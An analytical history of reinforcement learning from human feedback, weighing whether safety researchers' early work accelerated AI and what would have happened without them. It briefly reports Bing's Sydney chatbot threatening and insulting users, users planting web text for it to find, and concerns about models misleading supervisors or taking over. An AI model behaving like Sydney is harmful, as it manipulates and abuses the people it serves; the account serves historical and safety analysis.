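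Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also wrote that it relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two most suitable laboratories, but it did not name the advisers.

The grant shows the funder's close ties to the people who started the work on human feedback, but it is not evidence that the funder caused that work. The money was for OpenAI as a whole, and Christiano had been writing about training AI on human evaluations since 2015.

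In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the book *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that effective altruism guided Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research in general. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and treats uncontrollable AI as a priority. Many members of OpenAI's safety group were early followers. Hao cites estimates that sources linked to the movement gave more than $100 million to AI safety research in both 2021 and 2022, more than double the average of the previous seven years. Online forums also urged followers to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, which helped refill OpenAI's safety teams after Anthropic's founders left. Hao is harshly critical of the movement, but the account fits Open Philanthropy's stated aim in 2017 of having more safety researchers inside the leading laboratories.

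### Christiano's reasons

Christiano set out his reasons again in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He believed the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and train it on those judgments. Other alignment researchers were trying to write down human values formally, or to define properties such as having little impact on the world.

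He expected the simple version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on those problems, but gave several reasons for starting with plain human feedback.

One was that hardly anybody thought the approach was practical. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, believed that human judgments would cost too much, so they had no interest in what might go wrong later. The Atari and robot experiments countered this objection.

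He also thought that researchers had to build the basic method before they could study its failures. It is hard to persuade people to work on a problem that human feedback won't fix if nobody has tried human feedback or seen the problem. Building the method also showed which other work was needed because, according to Christiano, much of the earlier alignment research mattered only if learning from human judgments took an impractical number of them.

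Finally, progress on RLHF helps with more ambitious methods such as debate and recursive reward modeling, because they also train a system on judgments that are expensive to collect. Building RLHF also taught researchers what can be made to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replied that some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF in which AI assistants help the people giving feedback.

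Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, answered the same question in 2022 after a reader asked why people worried about safety worked on RLHF at all. Cotra believed that training on human feedback alone would probably end with AI systems taking over, but gave three reasons why the work had still been worth doing:

- Human feedback is better than automatic rewards, such as points for winning games or proving theorems, and laboratories needed to get used to it.
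- Researchers need it to work well before they can test debate, recursive reward modeling and similar ideas.
- It gives them a realistic baseline, so they can tell whether a new method is actually better.

Christiano also gave Cotra's second reason. Her first reason had only a partial effect, because developers have since returned to automatic rewards for tasks such as mathematics and programming, alongside human feedback. Cotra also thought that by 2022 safety researchers should not spend much more time refining plain human feedback.

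Some safety researchers objected that RLHF hides problems. A model trained to avoid behavior that looks bad may still behave badly in ways that look fine, and developers may then stop looking for a deeper solution. Christiano answered that researchers can still train and study models without RLHF. They can also train with a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger one check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisor. He added that without RLHF, developers would fix the visible problems with cruder methods rather than deeper ones. His first answer is sound for research, but it does not show that companies under commercial pressure will do these studies.

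He took more seriously the objection that training on evaluations cannot work for powerful AI, in which case the basic method is not a first step toward anything. He agreed that this would be a strong argument if true, but was not convinced that the approach must fail.

Christiano also admitted that he had been wrong to expect debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He was off by a factor of about a hundred. This weakens his case for starting early, because researchers could not build much on the early work until models were far larger. He also warned that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

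### What the papers meant by alignment

The first paper mentions safety only briefly. Christiano and colleagues opened the abstract with the practical need to give complex goals to AI systems. In the introduction, they connected this need to "concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems" and cited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control.

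In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used "misalignment" in two senses. The first was the gap between training a model to imitate people's summaries and wanting it to write good ones. Imitation treats a made-up fact as no worse than an unusual synonym, for example. The second was AI systems doing what people don't want, and "longer-term concerns" about this were part of their motivation. An invented fact in a summary does little harm and is easy to spot, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

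By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were writing about aligning language models with users' intentions. They cited invented facts, toxic text and ignored instructions as failures, and compared models by how often labelers preferred their answers. They still described the work as part of a broader program to align AI with human intentions, and said they wanted methods that would also work for future systems.

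The definition of alignment changed less than the dangers the papers mentioned. In 2018 Leike and colleagues described the problem as getting agents to act as their user intends. Christiano told Filan that an aligned AI is one that is trying to do what you want, and he used that definition when discussing catastrophe. InstructGPT's "user intent" is close to both. Later papers mentioned smaller dangers because they were about systems that customers were using.

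But the measurements don't test Christiano's definition, which concerns what a system is trying to do. A labeler's preference shows only whether the system's answer looks good to the labeler. In 2018 Christiano explained that this difference matters more as AI improves. "Do something that looks good to me" is a workable goal for a weak system, but when a system is much more capable than its judge, it is unclear even what the right behavior would be. RLHF trained InstructGPT to give answers that looked good to labelers, and aligning systems much more capable than their judges remained a plan.

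Ngo argues that the word "alignment" also became broader. At Anthropic, Ngo writes, the term "helpful" merged alignment with making models more capable, and "harmless" merged it with deciding which opinions and language a model may use. Ngo adds that most alignment researchers at OpenAI saw early work on filters and monitoring for the company's products as a step toward safeguards against much greater dangers.

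### Product work or a first step?

Hao writes that many people at OpenAI who feared catastrophic AI felt that the company had co-opted their work. Several safety projects, including RLHF and the study of scaling, became the basis of OpenAI's commercial success. They believed Altman was using their research for something directly opposed to their values. Hao does not name these people in the passage, so it is unclear how many there were or whether they had worked on RLHF.

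Ngo blames the researchers as well as the company. In *What just happened?* Ngo argues that the engineering soon had little to do with the theory behind it. Christiano's arguments for amplification often relied on the safety of imitating people, but the papers added reinforcement learning because it worked better. Ngo writes that little in the papers differs from what someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done. The methods that were supposed to follow RLHF mostly never arrived, and Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to develop them in a more principled way, neither of which got far.

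This last point is strong but slightly overstated. OpenAI did publish work on summarizing books, which tested a simple form of amplification. In 2022 it also released work on models that write critiques to help human judges, a step toward debate. Neither led to a full version of the 2018 proposals.

Ngo's charge of insincerity is weaker. Some safety researchers had argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and then used reinforcement learning on language models. Ngo takes this as evidence that they did not mean the argument. But an agent that learns in a game world gets nearly all its behavior from the reward, while RLHF starts from a language model and uses a KL penalty to discourage the policy from moving far from it. A person could sincerely worry about agents trained in game worlds and still accept RLHF.

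Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising work that people find hard to judge, defended the order of the research in a reply to Ngo. He argued that if researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the debating helped or the system was just benefiting from human labels. Ngo criticizes Anthropic, but Marks's point is an ordinary argument for testing a simple method first. Marks also thought that useful alignment research would almost inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment failures.

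Yudkowsky's opinion is harder to explain by self-interest. He is among the sternest critics of the AI laboratories, but he was pleased with the 2020 summarization paper because its authors had realized that training too hard against a reward model would break it, and had measured the effect. A purely commercial team would have had less reason to publish that experiment. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo called it surprising and moved somewhat toward the view that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

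The criticism fits the work from 2021 onward better than the earlier work. The work up to 2020 came from people with published safety arguments, and OpenAI had little to sell. From 2021, the alignment team was improving a product whose customers chose most of the training prompts, and alignment researchers worked on WebGPT with colleagues who had other aims. A member of that team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". By then, researchers' motives had little effect on how the company used their results.

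Irving later moved to the British government's AI institute and, in explaining the move, wrote that technical safety work in laboratories both improves safety and speeds up AI. Irving thought the arguments for doing this work were often correct but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

Ngo also faults Christiano for not criticizing OpenAI publicly while working there, because Christiano's reputation made the company's strategy look better founded than it was. Ngo admits that he was no braver himself and that he joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power. Christiano returned in September 2026 as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation's board includes the safety and security committee.

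## Would the method have been adopted without these researchers?

Arguments about whether the early work on RLHF did good or harm depend on what would have happened if these researchers had worked on something else. The difference between that and what actually happened is the work's counterfactual impact. If another team would have done the same work a month later, its impact was to make the method available a month sooner, however important the method turned out to be. The same delay applies to benefits and harms, so anyone who credits the work with giving safety research a head start of several years cannot also claim that companies would have had the method just as soon without it.

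Three questions are easy to run together:

- Would somebody have invented RLHF with deep neural networks?
- Would somebody have applied it to large language models between 2019 and 2022?
- Would companies have put it into products by late 2022?

The answer also depends on which researchers are assumed to be absent. Without Christiano, OpenAI would still have had Amodei, Irving and Schulman. Without everyone who came to the work out of concern about safety, it would also have lacked some of the people who pushed hardest for GPT-3, and might not have had a model worth training this way until later.

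### Christiano and Habryka, 2023

Christiano defended the early work in January 2023, writing that RLHF had barely affected companies' income so far. He expected the effect to grow as models improved, but he thought that by then somebody would certainly build it. He also expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of AI progress in general, because there were few of them and they were not trying to speed it up.

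Habryka objected that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version in the meantime. He excluded Anthropic because many of the same people worked there. He also complained that safety researchers had been making inconsistent arguments. For two years they had told him that a lack of RLHF could not be holding back sales of AI, since companies would otherwise already be working on it. They had also told him that their work mattered because it might not happen without them.

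Christiano answered that he had always expected companies to develop RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that he had wanted to do it earlier so that work on the next methods could begin. He also thought the work affected which method companies adopted, since without it they might have settled on a cruder one with no reward function that developers could adjust.

Schulman was his main example of someone who would have built RLHF, or something equally good, in any case. Schulman's account supports this, since he told Patel in 2024 that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him to work on language models, but GPT-3 had. Habryka rejected the example because he thought Schulman's concern for safety might have led him to drop the project if Christiano had argued strongly that it would help companies sell AI. Habryka wanted an example of an RLHF team with no link to Christiano's.

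Habryka's account of ChatGPT was too simple, because ChatGPT also had a stronger base model than GPT-3, conversational training data and a free website. He also put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, when it was closer to two and a half years. The longer gap strengthens his argument, because other laboratories had more time to build RLHF and still did not.

Christiano's example has a weakness that neither of them discussed. Schulman had invented PPO, but WebGPT also used a reward model trained on comparisons, and two members of the summarization team advised the project. Without the earlier work, Schulman would have had to develop the labeling process and learn about overoptimization himself, which he could probably have done, but it would have taken time.

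### Turning dollars into weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. People also credit GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and better chips with moving the industry. He argued that if each deserved that much credit, together they would account for the total many times over.

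Habryka replied with a rough estimate that total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including spending inside large technology companies. He guessed that it varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did. That would be $50 billion to $125 billion, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent.

Christiano accepted the figure after realizing how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He also corrected his own argument, since the variances of independent influences add up, not their sizes. If investment typically differs from what people expect by $100 billion, the variance is 100², or 10,000. An influence worth $10 billion contributes 10², or 100, so a hundred influences of that size could fit within the total variance.

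Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of Habryka's total. Christiano estimated that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to money, 2 to 5 percent more money for a year would add 2 to 5 percent of 52 weeks of progress, or 1 to 2.6 weeks. The actual gain would be smaller, because a laboratory that spends twice as much doesn't usually learn twice as fast.

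| Effect on the arrival of AGI | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release as a whole | 1 to 4 weeks sooner | 8 to 16 weeks sooner |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small, since supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect | At least half |

They agreed about the $10 billion, so the gap in the first row comes from other assumptions, the largest of which is how effective the money was. Habryka thought ChatGPT attracted investors who were aiming directly at AGI, and counted each of their dollars as three to five times as effective as an average dollar in AI. That turns 1 to 2.6 weeks into 3 to 13 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which raises the average.

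Christiano gave more weight to what would have happened soon anyway. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT brought the public's discovery forward by at most about 15 weeks, and AGI by much less. But GPT-4 might have been received differently if millions of people had not already been using a chatbot.

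The second row matters more for RLHF. Half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks gives a minimum of 4 to 8 weeks for the method. Christiano's estimate for himself was much lower. In a footnote added long afterward, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI a few days closer. His two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten.

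Neither of them based these numbers on measurements, and Christiano called his footnote a wild guess. The total is also uncertain. Another reader calculated that $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people, at $300,000 each and with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary. The largest technology companies each employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people, so the reader doubted that they could spend money on AI so quickly and suggested $50 billion for all the major companies together. If that was the total, $10 billion would be a fifth of it instead of a fiftieth or a twentieth.

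### Other people who learned from human ratings

Researchers outside OpenAI and DeepMind were using human judgments to train language systems before the GPT-2 project. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg University collected people's ratings of 800 machine translations, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions as the reward for a translation system. This raised the system's score on BLEU, the standard automatic measure of translation quality, by more than one point.

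Florian Böhm and colleagues published work even closer to OpenAI's in September 2019, the same month that Ziegler and colleagues published theirs. They trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles, then used reinforcement learning to train summarization systems against it. People rated the results higher than summaries from systems trained to score well on ROUGE, the usual automatic measure. The main steps are the same as OpenAI's, although the summarizers were much smaller than GPT-2 and the researchers did not keep collecting human ratings of their output during training.

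Natasha Jaques and colleagues, then mostly at the MIT Media Lab, used a different kind of feedback in 2019. They let people talk to chatbots online, then looked for signs of enjoyment, such as positive wording, laughter or longer replies. They trained new chatbots on these signals and kept the text fluent with the KL penalty from Jaques's earlier work.

The reward formula came from statisticians, the use of short clip comparisons came from Wilson and colleagues, and PPO came from a project with no special connection to safety. Because so many of the parts were available, and other groups were combining them for translation and summaries, somebody would almost certainly have invented RLHF with neural networks. But these groups could all read the 2017 paper, so their work shows that the idea spread easily, not that it would have appeared at the same time without OpenAI.

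They also stopped at a scale normal for university research. None of them had a model like GPT-3 or the money to have people judge tens of thousands of its answers.

### What Google was doing instead

Google's work is the best available evidence of what a well-funded laboratory would have done with large language models without these researchers. Google had invented the transformer, and it had plenty of computing power and its own reinforcement learning researchers. It improved its models in two ways other than reinforcement learning from human feedback.

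Before the InstructGPT paper appeared, other groups had published models trained by instruction tuning, which is supervised training on academic tasks rewritten as prompts. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model trained this way, in September 2021. T0 followed a month later, from a collaboration organized by the software company Hugging Face. Neither used human comparisons or reinforcement learning. OpenAI later compared both kinds of model with InstructGPT, which did better partly because it was trained on customers' requests. Supervised fine-tuning can also use such requests.

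Google's other approach was LaMDA, a chatbot it announced in May 2021 and described in detail in January 2022. Crowdworkers rated the model's replies for safety and for whether they were sensible, specific and interesting, and engineers trained the model to predict these ratings. To answer a user, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe and showed the one with the best predicted ratings. This is close to best-of-n with a reward model.

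Google had most of the components of a chatbot trained on human judgments, without the reinforcement learning. It was slow to release one mainly because it was reluctant to make LaMDA public. This fits Christiano's expectation that cruder methods would have achieved much of the same result.

The evidence from DeepMind favors Habryka. He didn't mention DeepMind, which had trained Gopher and Chinchilla with human feedback by September 2022, but a former OpenAI researcher had supervised that work. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that the only language work he knew of at DeepMind in 2018 and 2019 took place inside games. Ngo, Leike and others used imitation and RLHF to train characters in virtual worlds to follow written instructions, and most senior people thought a system needed some kind of body to become generally intelligent. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's account, in which Irving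 arrived from OpenAI, argued that language was enough, and tipped the balance toward large language models.

In a remark included in the same essay, Hassabis said that he had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", and that the team was right to go ahead anyway. If the head of the laboratory doubted the method in 2022, its use on language models was less inevitable than it looks now.

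Without OpenAI's safety researchers, RLHF on large language models would probably have come later, plausibly by a year or more. Between 2019 and ChatGPT's release, the prominent projects of this kind came from OpenAI, from a company founded by its former staff, and from a DeepMind team led by another former employee, so the three laboratories are not independent cases.

### The dispute over Bing

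In February 2023 Microsoft gave some Bing users a chatbot based on a new OpenAI model. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and it threatened and insulted users and told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Within days Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and in March it confirmed that the model was GPT-4.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows language models closely, had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney showed what the next best method could produce, and that such a product was not commercially viable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF, and offered to bet that with more supervised training alone it would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

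Others doubted that the comparison was fair. One person in the discussion thought Microsoft had done a poor job. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through reinforcement learning. Habryka accepted that the data might be to blame but was skeptical. Branwen pointed out that Sydney could also search the web, and that users were planting text online for it to find.

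Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's own first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, which used the company's main reinforcement learning methods, were sometimes unhinged too. Strange behavior from an early GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that nobody had used RLHF on it. Ngo nevertheless cites Sydney in *What just happened?* as a model trained without RLHF, stating Branwen's guess as fact.

Text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than text-davinci-002 on ordinary tests, which Christiano took as a sign that RLHF added little. Branwen answered that average performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. A large company may care more about that misbehavior, because one shocking conversation can become a news story. Another commenter guessed that RLHF is only modestly better than supervised training at producing good answers, but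 much better at preventing bad ones. If so, RLHF may have mattered more to the decision to release a chatbot than to how useful the chatbot was.

Ngo also cites InstructGPT to argue against Christiano, saying that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to a supervised fine-tuned model more than a hundred times as large. He misreads the result, since the larger model was the original GPT-3. The relevant figure is that labelers preferred InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size 73 percent of the time. Ngo relays Beth Barnes's caution that even the result he cites probably reflects training the model to suit those labelers' tastes.

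### How quickly others followed ChatGPT

After ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, other developers took up human feedback quickly.

| Date | Developer and model | Training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, ChatGLM-6B | RLHF, after supervised fine-tuning |
| March 2023 | Baidu, Ernie Bot | RLHF, named by the company as one of its main techniques |
| July 2023 | Meta, Llama 2-Chat | More than 1.4 million comparisons; best-of-n, then PPO |
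| September 2023 | Alibaba, Qwen-Chat | RLHF with PPO |
| December 2023 | Google, Gemini | RLHF |
| December 2023 | Mistral, Mixtral Instruct | DPO, which skips the separate reward model |

The first of these took less than four months, and Meta took less than eight. So a developer that had a good base model and wanted a chatbot could copy RLHF without much difficulty. In this sense, Christiano was right to predict that companies would do it once it mattered commercially. But these developers were following instructions that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had published, and they knew that the method had just helped produce a famous product. Their speed is weak evidence of how long they would have needed without those instructions or that knowledge.

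Meta's experience shows why the demonstration mattered. The Llama 2 team wrote that many of its members had at first preferred to have people write answers, because a written answer seemed to carry more information than a comparison. Reinforcement learning also had a reputation for instability, and language researchers knew little about it. Those members changed their minds after seeing how well it worked for its cost. If a well-funded team still had these doubts in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, a similar team in 2020 would have had less reason to try the method.

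Other projects from the same year support Christiano's view. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities trained a 65-billion-parameter model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. People judged its answers to be at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65 percent of cases and GPT-4's in 43 percent. Databricks, a data company, released a chatbot trained on about 15,000 examples written by its employees.

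Some of the supervised models depended on RLHF more than they appeared to. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, released in March 2023, on 52,000 examples they had generated with text-davinci-003. A model that imitates the output of an RLHF-trained model picks up some of what that model learned from people's preferences. Even the LIMA team chose its examples after ChatGPT had given people an idea of what a good assistant sounds like.

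Companies could therefore probably have sold useful chatbots by 2023 without reinforcement learning. RLHF would have reached products later, as a way to improve assistants they were already selling.

### Could GPT-3.5 have come in 2018?

Schulman has since said that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 earlier, in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. The page's headline makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT could have been built in 2018.

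TeamDay credits the interview to Patel, but it is not the one Patel published in May 2024, because Schulman describes using GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The remark appears to come from a late 2025 conversation with Michael Truell, who runs the coding-software company Cursor.

In support, Schulman mentioned nanoGPT, a program that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine. However, its standard demonstration reproduces only the smallest GPT-2, which is far below GPT-3.5, and uses chips that did not exist in 2018. The example shows how much simpler training became once people knew what worked, but not that a few people could have paid for a model like GPT-3.5 at the time.

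If Schulman is even partly right, a lack of knowledge held AI back more than a lack of equipment did, and people who brought the right ideas forward had more influence than Christiano supposes. Christiano thought technology mostly follows from fundamentals, while Habryka thought it depends more on particular people and events, and Christiano saw this as a lasting difference between them. Schulman's remark supports Habryka's view of the years before 2022, but the quick adoption of RLHF in 2023 supports Christiano's view of what happened once companies could see the result.

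### Could the work have waited?

The objection Christiano found most compelling concerned the benefits of the work, not its effect on companies. Debate and amplification, his main reasons for wanting RLHF early, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Such models would have several times as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, so nobody could have done the follow-up work properly in 2018 or 2020.

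Safety researchers could therefore have let product teams develop RLHF when they needed it. They could have spent those years on approaches that worked with small models, or on problems RLHF was not expected to solve. By the time debate was practical, they would have had a working method to build on, developed at the companies' expense.

The early start still had some benefits. OpenAI's researchers measured overoptimization in 2020, before most companies were using reward models, and they trained people who later worked on safety at several laboratories. It is harder to judge whether the early work led companies to a better kind of method, as Christiano hoped. Developers can now change an assistant's behavior by rewriting the principles behind its reward, which is the kind of control he wanted. But FLAN and LaMDA suggest that Google was heading toward methods that also used written instructions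 and human ratings.

He also foresaw that later models might need no new human data, because developers could ask a model which answer people would prefer. Anthropic began doing this for harmlessness in 2022. If nobody had worked on human comparisons before then, the first widely used form of RLHF might have taken most of its feedback from AI.

### Judgments since 2024

Ngo gives the most detailed later assessment, and he sides with Habryka. In *What just happened?* (2026) he calls ChatGPT's launch one of the events that did most to speed up AI. He does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world, because he doubts that anyone can reliably judge counterfactuals that large. He criticizes researchers for telling themselves that somebody else would do the work if they did not, when the person most likely to do it was usually another safety researcher who was saying the same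 thing.

This criticism of the excuse is a good one, and the histories of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind support it. If all three groups had held back, the delay could have been much longer than if only one had. One person can correctly expect their own decision to make little difference, even though a whole community making the same decision would make a large one. Christiano's figure of a few days and Habryka's of several weeks can therefore both be reasonable, because Christiano was estimating his own effect and Habryka was asking about a line of work.

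They also disagreed about whether a delay would have helped. Christiano argued that if people had avoided RLHF, they would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up in a rush. He thought this rush would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. He would rather the decisive training run cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company that already spends a lot can't easily spend ten times more the next year.

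Ngo replied that this reasoning can excuse speeding up anything. Safety researchers had used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. The supply of chips was the last such limit, and by 2026 companies were spending enormous sums to expand it. Some of the same researchers now expect AI to improve its own software quickly even without more chips. Ngo's reply shows that the argument is too convenient as a general rule, but not that Christiano was wrong about RLHF, which made existing models easier to use without making them much more knowledgeable.

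Sam Marks of Anthropic asked Ngo to weigh the benefits of safety research as carefully as its harms. Marks thinks today's models could have been much worse. They mostly don't cause the damage they could, and many write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of this down to luck. Marks works on supervising AI at a company that sells it, and Ngo has left two such companies and regrets much of what he did there, so each has personal reasons for his view.

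Some evidence comes from cases where people reportedly did hold back. According to *What just happened?*, the researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its reasoning before it answers) more than a year before it became common. Ngo understands that Janus kept fairly quiet about it for fear of speeding up AI. In a reply to Ngo, a member of a research group in Prague recalls that in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models a place to work through problems, and software that would let them act on their own. The group chose not to write about these ideas, but other people developed all of them anyway, and the group got almost no credit for its restraint.

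These cases suggest that withholding a simple idea delays it only briefly. RLHF was harder to reproduce because it needed a large model, trained labelers and software that took OpenAI years to get right, so withholding it would probably have caused a longer delay.
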